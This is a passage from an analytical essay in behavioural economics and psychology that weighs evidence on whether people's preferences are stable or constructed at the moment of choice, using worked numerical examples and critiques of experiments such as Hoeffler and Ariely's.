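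Agranov and Ortoleva tested this by asking participants some questions several times in a row and telling them about the repetition. Participants had no time to forget the question or develop a new taste, yet 71 percent gave different answers. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that almost all the variation occurred in "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, see the experiment as evidence that participants mixed their answers deliberately. They also cite a study by Dwenger and colleagues in which many people chose to let a lottery decide between two allocations.

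But all three explanations predict that choices will vary on hard questions. A person who is nearly indifferent loses almost nothing by switching, and if she is asked the same question three times, she may think the experimenter expects some variety.

*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) separates the explanations by offering people their own mixtures. The preregistered experiment, run in July and August 2025, had 900 participants, 300 in each of three versions. In the basic version, participants first saw pairs of lotteries and used a slider to build the mixture they preferred. A participant might choose 70 percent A and 30 percent B. Later she used the slider again to divide the weight between A and her mixture. If she built the mixture because she liked it best, she should now put all the weight on it (Adeney also accepted 90 percent). If the 70 percent only meant that she leaned towards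 A, she should lean towards A again, because the mixture contains less A. Participants could also skip a question and receive an undisclosed lottery, as people who could not rank the options might do.

In another version, participants made ten separate choices between A and B, and the proportion of times they chose each became their mixture. A third version used the slider but told people that lotteries from the first part would return. The table gives the percentage of mixed answers that fit each explanation, next to the percentage that would fit if people had set the weights in the second part at random. Some answers fit both explanations.

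| Version | Deliberate mixing | If random | Error | If random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8 | 18.2 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Slider, with notice | 23.7 | 18.2 | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| Ten choices | 11.4 | 18.2 | 78.4 | 68.1 |

Adeney concludes that noisy choice explains most of the variation. Few people treated their mixture as a favourite, which is strong evidence against deliberate mixing as the main cause. The evidence for error is weaker than "three quarters" makes it look, because random answers would have fitted error more than two thirds of the time. The notice also raised the share that fitted deliberate mixing above the random level, so some participants in the other versions may not have recognised their own mixtures. People also generally value lotteries less when they have more possible outcomes, which would have counted against a mixture even if they had built it on purpose.

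Uncertainty is the hardest of the three to measure. Participants in the basic slider version skipped only 8.7 percent of the first questions, and when they skipped one, they still answered the related question later 76 percent of the time. Adeney regards the skip rate as a lower bound on uncertainty, because people tend to prefer answering. Someone who has no idea which lottery she prefers can leave the slider near the middle instead of skipping.

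### What response times add

People take longer over close decisions, whether they are judging which of two numbers is larger or which of two colours they prefer. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this pattern, instead of assumptions about noise, to infer preferences. Suppose a person chooses A 60 times out of 100 and B 40 times. If her choices of B are slow, then B was only slightly ahead when she chose it, and A must have the higher average utility. But if they are very fast, B may have been far ahead on those occasions, so the majority for A doesn't show that A has the higher average utility.

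The exact condition is that, for every time limit t, she chose A within t at least as often as she chose B within t. In symbols, p(A) × F(A, t) ≥ p(B) × F(B, t), where p(A) is the frequency of A and F(A, t) is the share of her A choices that took no longer than t. When this holds, every random utility model that fits the data, and in which larger utility differences produce faster choices, assigns A an average utility at least as high as B's. The noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero.

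Because the method assumes so little, it often can't identify which option a person prefers. It can never favour the option she chose less often, because a long enough time limit covers all her choices. In the lottery example it would support neither option, because she takes the certain payment more often but her fastest choices would all be for the lottery.

Where the response-time method applies, it predicts well. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023) applied a related version, which assumes symmetric noise, to two sets of repeated lottery choices. If a person quickly chooses A over some third option and slowly chooses B over the same option, the method predicts that she will choose A over B. It correctly predicted 76 and 72 percent of choices from pairs it had not used, compared with at most 60 and 59 percent for the standard models.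 To predict exact choice frequencies, they also assumed that noise has the same form for every pair, as in logit, and the advantage disappeared.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani tested the same two datasets for intransitive preferences, where someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. The method revealed a preference for 57 percent of choices in the first dataset and 77 percent in the second. Among the cycles of options in which it revealed every preference, 19 percent in the first dataset and 14 percent in the second were intransitive. One participant mostly chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425, and the $425 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one. People often made a series of small trades like this, but reversed it when they compared the first and last options directly.

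Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. That would follow from the true frequencies and response times, but this participant saw each pair only 20 times. For the last pair in the cycle, the participant chose one option 12 times and the other 8, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, estimated the error rate for each choice from how often people reversed it on a repeat, and found very few people who repeated intransitive patterns. So some people may have steady preferences that don't form an ordering, but these figures are weak evidence of how common such preferences are.

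### Utilities and evidence gathered on the spot

Suppose a person's choice frequencies fit the logit formula, her pairs satisfy the inequalities, and her response times indicate the same preferences. A fixed utility could have produced data that pass all these tests, but so could a process with no stored utility. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence for and against each option until the balance reaches a threshold, and then chooses. The more the evidence favours A on average, the more often she picks A and the sooner she tends to decide. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the standard versions of this model always generate data that satisfy their response-time condition.

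The evidence in the model might come from a utility that a person has had for years and reads with some noise, or from whatever memories surface while she looks at the options, as in Weber and Johnson's account of choosing among CDs. If three quarters of her memory searches favour A, she chooses A 75 percent of the time. A long-held utility read with noise could produce the same percentage, and the estimated gap would be 1.10 in both cases.

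That number helps predict what she will choose in the same conditions. In the supermarket that alternated French and German music, an analyst with data only from days with French music could estimate a stable gap in favour of French wine and accurately forecast the next such day, but the forecast would be wrong for a day with German music.

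## The case that preferences are stable and choices reveal them

The analyst in the supermarket goes wrong by leaving the music out of the estimate. Economists who believe in stable preferences think that most apparent changes of mind similarly arise because the observer has missed something. They disagree about what is missed, which may be a hidden price, a growing skill, or the fact that the person is still finding out what she likes. Some economists go further and treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in choices, so nothing in the mind has to be stable.

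### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977) took the boldest position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, arguing that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They said that economists who explain a change in behaviour by a change in taste stop looking for other causes, whereas those who assume constant tastes have to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

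Stigler and Becker argue that people can come to listen to more music without their tastes changing, although Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In their account, people don't want records or concert tickets for their own sake, but combine them with time and skill to produce "music appreciation". An hour of listening yields more appreciation for someone who can follow a fugue, a skill she learned by listening. As her skill grows, each unit of appreciation takes her less time, so she consumes more of it, even though her taste for it is the same as before.

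Suppose an hour of her time is worth 20. At first an hour of listening produces one unit of appreciation, so a unit costs 20, and she consumes 5 units a week in 5 hours. A year later an hour produces two units, and a unit costs 10. If she now wants 14 units, she listens for 7 hours, and her friends say she has developed a taste for music. If she wants only 8, she listens for 4 hours. Her hours rise only if her demand for appreciation is elastic, which here means that halving the price more than doubles the quantity. (The full calculation also subtracts the time that today's listening will save her later, which gives young people a reason to listen as an investment.)

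With heroin, by contrast, past use makes each dose yield less "euphoria", so euphoria becomes more expensive and the user consumes less of it. But if the yield halves and she cuts her euphoria only from 10 units to 8, she needs 16 doses where she used to need 10. Stigler and Becker therefore regard heroin addiction as the result of inelastic demand, not the cause of it. They predict that a tax would reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good only slightly, but would reduce use of a beneficially addictive one much more.

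Stigler and Becker also explain habit, advertising and fashion without assuming that tastes change. Older people adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings because their skills suit the old surroundings and they have fewer years to benefit from new ones. Advertising persuades a buyer, rightly or wrongly, that jewellery brings more prestige, so prestige seems cheaper. Fashionable clothes bring social distinction, which is scarce, so a person has to spend more on it when her neighbours do.

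The obvious complaint is that this method can explain anything. An article in Mises Daily gives the example of someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year. Most people would say his tastes had changed. According to the article, Stigler and Becker rule out such changes by definition, calling them changes in "consumption capital", and nobody can ever see the constant tastes behind them.

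Stigler and Becker present constant tastes as an assertion about the world, which economists should judge by how useful its explanations are. Explanations based on changes in taste have "endless degrees of freedom", whereas those based on prices must be consistent with the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Stigler and Becker also propose a way to distinguish harmful addictions from beneficial ones. An economist can estimate the elasticity of demand for euphoria or appreciation by measuring how much people cut back when all the inputs become more expensive by a known percentage. High elasticity suggests a beneficial addiction and low elasticity a harmful one.

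But this procedure classifies addictions without testing the theory. If someone's hours rise with exposure, Stigler and Becker can call the activity beneficial when demand is elastic and harmful when it is inelastic, so either result fits their theory. A researcher would need a separate measure of skill to contradict them. If a listener had clearly become better at appreciating music, and her hours rose although her demand was inelastic, their model would be wrong about her. *Demand*, a survey of research on cultural tastes, cites Italian data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. Skill could explain the difference, but people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

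Even if Stigler and Becker are right that a person's taste for music appreciation is fixed, her ranking of records can still change. A listener who used to choose pop over Bach may now choose Bach, and a shop recommending records to her has to treat this as a preference shift. The case for stability also doesn't depend on their claim that everyone's tastes are alike. They admit they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

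### Preferences people have yet to discover

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the experimental economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have coherent preferences but can be wrong about what they want, so their first choices in an unfamiliar task may not reflect those preferences. With practice, feedback and enough at stake, they arrive at considered choices that do. Stigler and Becker explain a listener's growing enjoyment of Bach as an acquired skill, whereas Plott would say she discovered a preference she already had. On his view, we should expect early choices to be inconsistent, and psychology explains why people deviate from their preferences, not what those preferences are.

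Practice could help in two ways. A person may learn what the options are like. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, model this kind of learning, and open with the Dr. Seuss character who is urged to try green eggs and ham before deciding that he doesn't like them. Until people have tried things, they may make choices that are worse for them by their own lights. Or a person may already know the options and learn how the task works. Someone who has to put a price on a bet may start too high simply because sellers usually do, and stop after it has cost her a few good sales. (Decision noise is another possibility, and some economists use it to explain why people choose one bet and price the other higher.)

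The hypothesis is easy to defend against contrary evidence, because if people are still inconsistent after ten rounds, a defender can ask for twenty. For a fair test, researchers have to decide in advance how much practice and feedback is enough. If people's choices are still inconsistent after that, the hypothesis is false for that task.

Plott's claim could also fail even if people become consistent. Suppose a participant chooses a safe bet over a risky one but puts a higher price on the risky one. She can remove the contradiction by changing her choice or her prices, and if she had a preference all along, it should determine which she changes. To test this, an experimenter could randomly assign half of a large group to practise choosing between the bets and the other half to practise pricing them, all for real money, and then have everyone do both tasks. If Plott is right, about the same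 proportion of each half should end up favouring the safe bet. If instead those who practised choosing settle on the safe bet in both tasks, and those who practised pricing settle on the risky one, then practice has created stable preferences rather than revealed ones they already had.

Plott had another reason for his confidence. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he keeps it because no alternative "accomplishes so much". Its successes include models of bidding and speculation in laboratory markets. These successes support discovered preferences less than they appear to, because researchers in such experiments often supply the preferences themselves, for instance by promising a trader five dollars for each token she holds at the end. Trading well shows that she can pursue a value she knows, but not that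 she could work out what a bet or a new drink is worth to her.

### Preferences as patterns in choices

For a behaviourist, the shopper has no preference in her mind to discover, so it makes no difference whether she consulted a mental list or was influenced by the music. Samuelson's 1938 programme pointed towards this view, and the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took it furthest in "The Case for Mindless Economics". Dietrich and List find three claims in that paper: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent, and a theory should ideally represent people as maximising something.

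Gul and Pesendorfer, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), argue that a new theory based on brain scans either predicts new choices, in which case economists can test it by observing choices, or adds nothing for them. Econlib (2006) argues that psychology and economics are not that far apart, since both study people making decisions. It grants that findings in one field cannot contradict another field with a wholly different subject, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure can reveal some of its content.

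Evidence about mental processes can hardly count against the behaviourist position, which holds that a person has a preference as long as her choices follow a pattern. She can have one even if she gathers evidence afresh for each choice, as in the drift-diffusion model. The philosopher Johanna Thoma counts this as an advantage, since economists can apply one theory to people who decide in quite different ways. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, replies that functionalism has the same advantage. A functionalist identifies a preference with whatever inner state plays the right part in producing choices, and leaves open how the brain does it.

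However, if a preference is only a pattern in behaviour, it is only as stable as that behaviour. The participants who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other behaved inconsistently, so defining preferences without reference to the mind doesn't solve the problem. A behaviourist can coherently say that they had one preference when choosing and another when pricing, and that their responses revealed both. But this gives up the single ordering that most people hoped to find.

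Mentalists such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman object that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Beck illustrates this with an example from Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who knows only what she ate will conclude that she likes wasabi and probably expect her to eat more.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) replies that the options should be described as the chooser believes them to be. Sam chose something she took to be avocado. The description must also include any feature she perceives that would change her choice. Once the observer describes the options this way, her preference is still a pattern in her choices. Thoma calls this "a limited mentalism". Beck objects that the features that would change Sam's choice are exactly the ones her preferences respond to,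 so Thoma has reintroduced motives under another name.

That seems too quick. An observer can learn that a feature matters to Sam, without knowing why, by offering her the same food with and without it. Her beliefs are the bigger difficulty, because the natural way to learn what she thought was in the bowl is to ask her, and Gul and Pesendorfer don't allow that kind of evidence.

Another objection is that if a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, it cannot explain those choices. "She ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" would mean that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that some explanations work by bringing many facts under one pattern, without naming a cause. We learn something when we find that a single preference ordering accounts for fifty of a customer's purchases.

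Dietrich and List think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to find out how people lived, and economists who observe only choices can likewise draw conclusions about minds. They add that when a science's best theories refer to something, scientists should provisionally accept that it exists. If this argument works, it shows that people have preferences in some sense, but not that those preferences are stable, because an economist could accept it and still think preferences vary with how people are asked.

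The dispute has practical consequences when circumstances change. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma discusses an example of someone who drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but has tea before an important meeting to stay calm. Beck imagines an observer who has seen her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits all the observed choices, but it misdescribes how she decides and wrongly predicts that she will choose coffee on the first day with an important meeting. The supermarket analyst is in the same position. A mentalist who asks her why she drinks coffee might foresee the error.

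Thoma draws a different conclusion from the coffee drinker. An ordering that fits all the drinker's choices would have to rank very specific options, such as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. Thoma sees little evidence that people form such detailed attitudes before they choose, so she prefers to treat the ordering as a description of behaviour. Psychologists who think people construct their preferences could accept her premise as it stands.

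### Dispositions towards things not yet invented

Itamar Simonson, a consumer psychologist, made his name with experiments in which the menu changed what people chose. But in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2007), he argued that his field had overemphasized the construction of preferences. Researchers had designed their experiments to bring out construction, he said, and had neglected the "inherent preferences" that people hold for long periods before anyone tests them. He thinks these preferences matter most when little in the situation steers people, and above all when people experience a product for themselves. They can even concern products that do not exist yet. For example, someone might have been disposed to enjoy the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive controller years before it went on sale.

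Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree, but they think the dispositions are for broad qualities. Someone who will later enjoy the Wii already wants lifelike games, and a child who has never eaten chocolate may like sweet things and so prefer chocolate to broccoli after tasting both. These broad wants may last for years, while people work out what they imply for a particular purchase only when making it. Someone may always want a faster computer but decide only in the shop how much a faster processor matters.

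Kivetz and colleagues also use some of the evidence for constructed preferences to argue for stable ones. A decoy makes a similar option look better only if the buyer can see that the decoy is worse, so she must already prefer, say, higher quality and lower prices. This is a good point, but it covers only easy comparisons, since almost everyone prefers a better product at the same price. It doesn't answer the harder question of whether people know in advance how much extra money a given improvement in quality is worth to them.

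They cite a formula by Amos Tversky and Simonson that has room for both kinds of preference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the value an option has in any context, g(x, S) is what the menu S adds to it, and θ is the weight of the context. Suppose v is 5 for A and 4 for B, and the menu adds 2 to B and nothing to A. If θ = 0, a person chooses A. If θ = 1, B scores 6 and she chooses B, although v has not changed. The dispute is then partly about how large θ is. To estimate θ, a researcher has to observe choices from several menus, because if a shop always displayed the same decoy, the decoy's effect would look like part of B's value.

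*Preference construction and preference stability* objects that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that construction can affect how people experience a product as well as how they expect to experience it. If a high price makes a pillow feel more comfortable, sleeping on it will not reveal a preference that is free of context. Kivetz and colleagues also concede that it is hard to test whether an inherent preference was behind any particular choice. When Simonson immediately liked a pillow in a shop, it may have activated a dormant preference, or he may have been attracted by something in the shop that he didn't notice.

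Preferences for things not yet invented are especially easy to claim in hindsight, since anyone who likes a new product was in some sense disposed to like it. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring the disposition first. For example, they could record how much children like sweet things before they have tasted chocolate, then randomly assign them to try it in different settings. If the early measure predicted which children liked chocolate regardless of the setting, Simonson would have good evidence that they already had the preference.

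## The case that preferences are constructed when a choice is made

Psychologists who think people construct their preferences can accept that a child who likes sweet things is disposed to enjoy chocolate. But they doubt that such dispositions settle harder choices, in which a person has to give up one thing she wants to get another. Someone choosing between a flat at £900 a month with a 40-minute journey to work and one at £1,000 with a 30-minute journey may have to work out for the first time what saving ten minutes on each journey is worth to her. They think her answer depends partly on how she works it out.

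In Slovic's account, people facing such a choice behave as if they were solving a problem. They cancel out features that the options share, ignore small differences, or look for further reasons until one option seems better in every respect. He quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that there may be "nothing to be maximized" because people's goals are too different to measure on one scale.

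Most statements of the view allow for preferences that people already have. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 2006 collection, also called *The Construction of Preference*, says that people "sometimes" have to construct preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) write that consumers "often" lack well-defined preferences because they can process only a limited amount of information.

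Even on this moderate view, measuring a preference can help shape it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare the task to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" for doing it well. Slovic applies the idea to surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland, and to medicine, where a doctor who explains two treatments may help create the patient's preference between them. He cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who advises doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

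### Strategies and response scales

In *Behavioral Decision Research*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992) treat both judgement and choice as constructive. Much of their work concerns the strategies people use. Suppose a tenant scores three flats from 0 to 10 on each of three attributes.

| Flat | Journey (weight 5) | Rent (weight 3) | Size (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 68 |
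| B | 9 | 3 | 4 | 62 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 8 | 65 |

If she adds up the weighted scores, she chooses A. If she looks only at the journey, because it matters most to her, she chooses B. If she views C first and takes the first flat that scores at least 5 on everything, she chooses C. Adding up the scores takes more effort than the shortcuts, so she has to balance accuracy against effort. Affonso, Janiszewski and Bettman (2021), in *Boundaries of Constructive Choice*, add that the balance depends on whether being accurate or saving effort comes to mind more easily. When people have both goals in mind, they search less as the decision gets harder.

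The tenant's weights are fixed in this example, so a defender of stable preferences can say that she prefers A and that her shortcuts sometimes lead her to choose something else. The case for construction is stronger if the weights themselves depend on the task, and Slovic describes evidence that they do. According to the scale compatibility hypothesis, an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone pricing a bet answers in dollars, so the prize should get more weight, both because it is already in dollars while the probability of winning has to be converted, and because the question draws attention to money.

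If this is why people choose one bet and put a higher price on another, they should do it less when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky found the reversal in 41 percent of cases with money prizes, but in only 24 percent with prizes such as dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. In another study, a computer recorded what participants looked at. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them, while those who did not reverse showed little difference. The hypothesis evidently explains part of the effect, but the remaining 24 percent must have other causes, possibly including noise.

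The task can also favour whichever attribute people consider most important. In 1975 Slovic had participants adjust pairs of options until they were equally good, for example two baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs. In a later session the participants chose between the options in each pair. They tended to choose the player with the better batting average, which they considered more important. Careless matching would not explain this, because it should have led to choices in both directions. Slovic proposed that people want a reason for their choice, and that being better on the most important attribute is an easy one to give.

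### Recall and comparison

Weber and Johnson's account of how people choose CDs, in which whatever they recall first makes other things harder to recall, is part of what later became known as query theory. A homeowner setting a price for her house first asks herself what is good about it, while a buyer starts with the drawbacks. The seller therefore ends up with more reasons to value the house highly, even if both know the same things about it.

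Weber and Johnson's best evidence comes from experiments in the 1980s by the marketing researcher Stephen Hoch. He asked people to list reasons for and against buying a product, in one order or the other, and then to predict whether they would buy it. They gave more reasons for whichever side came first. Those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy, even though everyone had listed both kinds of reasons. When Hoch added a delay between the lists and the prediction, this effect disappeared, as it should if the interference in memory is brief. But the second list then had more influence than the first, which interference does not explain. Participants also only predicted what they would buy, and they might have been more careful when spending their own money.

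Money may be a special case. Weber and Johnson point out that people can quickly say what a can of Diet Coke costs, but struggle to name something that costs $400. In their experiments, buyers and sellers of mugs said a lot about the mug but almost never mentioned what else they could do with the money. Someone who says what she would pay for a mug may therefore be reporting mainly on the mug, having hardly considered other uses for the money.

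Their chapter also relies on priming studies that now look less reliable, such as one in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age, a result other researchers later failed to reproduce. Hoch's findings do not depend on hidden cues, because he asked for the reasons openly.

Query theory is about reasons. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, offer a similar account of how people value amounts of money, time and risk. They assume that nobody has a lasting internal scale for any of these. All a person can do is recall some other amounts and judge whether the one in front of her is larger or smaller. Its value to her is its relative rank:

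r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of amounts in the sample, including the one she is judging, and R is that amount's rank, counting from the worst. Suppose she is offered £50 and recalls gains of £5, £10, £20 and £100. The £50 ranks fourth out of five, so its value is 3/4. If she had recalled £20, £60, £80 and £100 instead, the £50 would have ranked second, with a value of 1/4.

No sample can make her rank £40 above £50, but the sample can change her choice when she has to trade one attribute for another, as with the two flats. Suppose she recalls ten rents and ten journeys, and adds up each flat's ranks among them. If four of the rents fall between £900 and £1,000 and only two of the journeys fall between 30 and 40 minutes, the flats differ by 0.4 in rank on rent and 0.2 on journey, so she takes the cheaper one. A friend with the same wants might recall two such rents and four such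 journeys, and take the flat closer to work.

To predict which amounts people recall, Stewart and colleagues assumed that amounts come to mind roughly as often as they occur in the world, and examined a year of payments into current accounts at a British bank. Small payments were far more common than large ones, so most of the amounts that £1,000 outranks are also below £500. The theory therefore predicts that receiving £1,000 feels less than twice as good as receiving £500. Most theories of choice assume this rather than derive it.

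Stewart and colleagues also try to explain why losses weigh more than gains. Small payments out of the accounts were slightly more common than small payments in, so a loss should rank higher among losses than a gain of the same size ranks among gains. This predicts the right direction, but the difference looks too small. In their curves, frequency is proportional to the amount raised to the power −0.93 for gains and −0.96 for losses. If amounts run from £1 to £100,000, a loss of £100 would rank only about an eighth higher than a gain of £100, whereas experiments have often found that losses weigh about twice as much.

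In a later review, Stewart argues that the risks and rewards people encounter shape the risks they take. If so, two people with the same underlying attitude to risk could differ in how cautious they seem because they have seen different prices and prizes. The psychologist Nick Chater goes further and doubts that there is such an attitude, in "The Non-Existence of Risk Attitude", an article he wrote with Petter Johansson and Lars Hall for *Human Preferences and Risky Choices*. In his book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that the brain improvises beliefs and desires in general rather than consulting a hidden store of them.

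Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, illustrate this with someone who will pay only 20p to avoid a pain, but a few minutes later will happily pay 40p to avoid the same pain. They suggest that people want to be consistent but have no absolute representation of the pain to check their answers against. This is a much stronger claim than Slovic's, which allows that people have settled opinions about things like breakfast cereals. It also goes further than the example supports, because someone who can't put a price on pain may still reliably prefer less of it to more. Decision by sampling also depends on memory, since people have to remember the prices and payments they compare. Chater's claim is therefore best understood as saying that memory contains no finished preferences.

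### Ten considerations and no ranking

A calculation shows how a person could choose in this way. Suppose she holds ten considerations about options A and B, six favouring A and four favouring B. When someone asks her to choose, she recalls three at random and chooses the option that most of them favour. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 20 contain three considerations favouring A and another 60 contain two, so she chooses A 80 times out of 120, or 67 percent of the time.

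Now suppose the question first reminds her of a consideration that favours B. She then recalls two more from the remaining nine, and chooses A only if both favour it. Both do in 15 of the 36 possible pairs, or 42 percent. She has no stored ranking of A and B, and she usually chooses A when asked one way and B when asked the other, even though her ten considerations are the same.

A person could also be perfectly consistent without a stored ranking. If nine considerations favoured A and one favoured B, any three that a question brought to mind would include at least two for A. Steady answers are therefore not evidence against Chater's view, and this may be why people give them about sweets and olives.

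With the original six and four, A does better as she recalls more:

| Considerations recalled | A wins, neutral question | A wins, question brings up B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 74% | 60% |
| 7 | 83% | 76% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

A defender of stable preferences could say that the person choosing has preferred A all along, and that choosing after three considerations is a hasty way to find out. *Contextual Deliberation and Preference Construction* develops a similar theory, in which people start with a preference ordering they do not yet know and deliberate to learn about it. The context affects how they deliberate, so it can also affect which option they end up preferring.

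But the numbers support this reading only because the example assumes that the list of considerations is complete, that they all count equally, and that she recalls them without bias. If recalling B's advantages makes A's harder to recall, as query theory predicts, further thought may not correct the imbalance. And someone choosing a career may keep thinking of new considerations that depend on where she started, so there may be no final total for her to discover.

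### Preferences that settle with experience

Hoeffler and Ariely, who contrasted first-time and experienced buyers of pushchairs, think preferences are sometimes stable and sometimes constructed. To watch preferences become stable, they used unpleasant noises because they wanted a domain in which nobody had any experience.

In their first study, 84 students earned points by listening to sounds that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they were worth. The students prepared in one of four ways, with 20 trials each. Some only read descriptions of sounds, and some also heard them. Others made easy choices, in which the worse option was the same sound for fewer points. The rest made hard choices, such as whether to accept a louder sound for more points. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new sounds, listened to each sound they chose, and rated all ten. A choice counted as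 a violation if the student later rated the rejected sound higher.

In the group that had read about and heard the sounds, violations fell from 35 percent of choices in the first block to 21 percent in the last. Violations fell significantly in every group except the one that had practised hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices had already stabilised that group's preferences. But they found no significant difference in total violations in any of their three planned comparisons between groups. With about 21 students per group, the lack of a significant trend in one group is also weak evidence that its preferences were already stable.

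Another problem with the measure is that it compares every choice with ratings from the end of the session, which are closest in time to the last choices. Someone whose preferences drifted steadily and never settled would also show fewer violations towards the end. The finding about confidence is more convincing. Students who had practised easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had practised hard ones, although they were no more consistent. How sure people feel may therefore reflect how easy their earlier choices were more than whether their preferences have settled.

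The second study asked 182 students about familiar products such as bicycles. Half chose between two models and half only read about the models. All the students then estimated how important each attribute was and gave a range around each estimate. Those who had chosen gave narrower ranges, but the p-value for the difference was 0.055 on a one-sided test, and would be about 0.11 on a conventional two-sided test. Hoeffler and Ariely had also asked how important each attribute was to the average student, which is a strange way to measure whether someone's own preferences are stable.

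In the third study, 39 students chose for themselves from 12 sets of three microwave ovens, then rated all six ovens in the study. Over the 12 choices, they became faster and more certain about the importance of each attribute. Violations, in which a student chose an oven she did not rate highest of the three, fell from 60 percent in the first half to 49 percent in the second. Random choice would produce violations about 67 percent of the time, so the students did little better than chance at first and improved only modestly.

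The studies make it plausible that practice with trade-offs brings some consistency, but they don't show that people end up with stable preferences. Other research suggests that the kind of experience matters. Carlson and Bond (2006) found that context affected people less if they had seen the range of attribute levels beforehand. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

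It is also unclear how stable people should want their preferences to be. As Simon (2008) points out, if a preference constructed for one decision lasted, it would limit a person's freedom in many later decisions involving the same attributes. For example, a tenant who decided in a hurry that ten minutes of travel were worth £100 might be better off forgetting that valuation.

### What the claim rules out

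Every choice involves some processing, even if it is only reading the labels. If any processing were enough to make a preference constructed, no choice could count as evidence against the claim. *Values and preferences*, a review by Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, finds the same problem with defining construction as sensitivity to context, because preferences depend on goals and goals depend on context. It suggests that researchers ask how much people calculate when they choose.

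People who work out their preferences when they make a choice may still reach the same answer every time. The claim that preferences are constructed therefore conflicts with the economists' view only if it means that people's rankings depend on features of the task that they would consider irrelevant, and that no ranking they already had explains the result.

The rival explanation is that people have fixed preferences but make random errors when choosing. Variation alone favours neither account, but they differ on whether a question can change which option most people choose. If someone prefers A and makes errors that are equally likely to favour either option, a more confusing question could lower A's share from 67 percent towards 50, but not below it. In the sampling example, the question lowers it to 42 percent. Errors that always favoured B could do the same, but they would not be random,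 and we would still need to explain why the question produced them. Compatible scales and the order of recall are explanations of that kind.

The two accounts also differ in how often they predict that a person's answers to two related questions will agree. A person who answers both from the same three considerations will favour the same option both times. If she recalls three afresh for each question, or has a fixed preference with independent errors of the same size, her answers will agree only 56 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9). If people construct preferences from shared memories, then, two answers given a minute apart should agree more often than two given a month apart. An experimenter would have to disguise the connection between the questions, since people might otherwise remember their first answer and repeat it.

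An experimenter could adapt the test of Plott's hypothesis to check whether people construct their preferences or gradually discover an ordering they already had. She would ask half of a large group what is good about A and the other half what is good about B, then let everyone list considerations until they can think of no more. A lasting difference in what the halves choose would count against discovery. If they chose alike, Chater could still reply that they had improvised the same answer, but his claim would then be about how memory works and would make little difference to predicting what people choose after careful thought.

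## Whether the way of asking changes the preference

Preference reversals are the best-known evidence against procedure invariance. Psychologists have usually concluded from them that people had no preexisting preference, while some economists have concluded that one of the two methods measures preferences badly. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences combined with ordinary noise would also produce much of the evidence.

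### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

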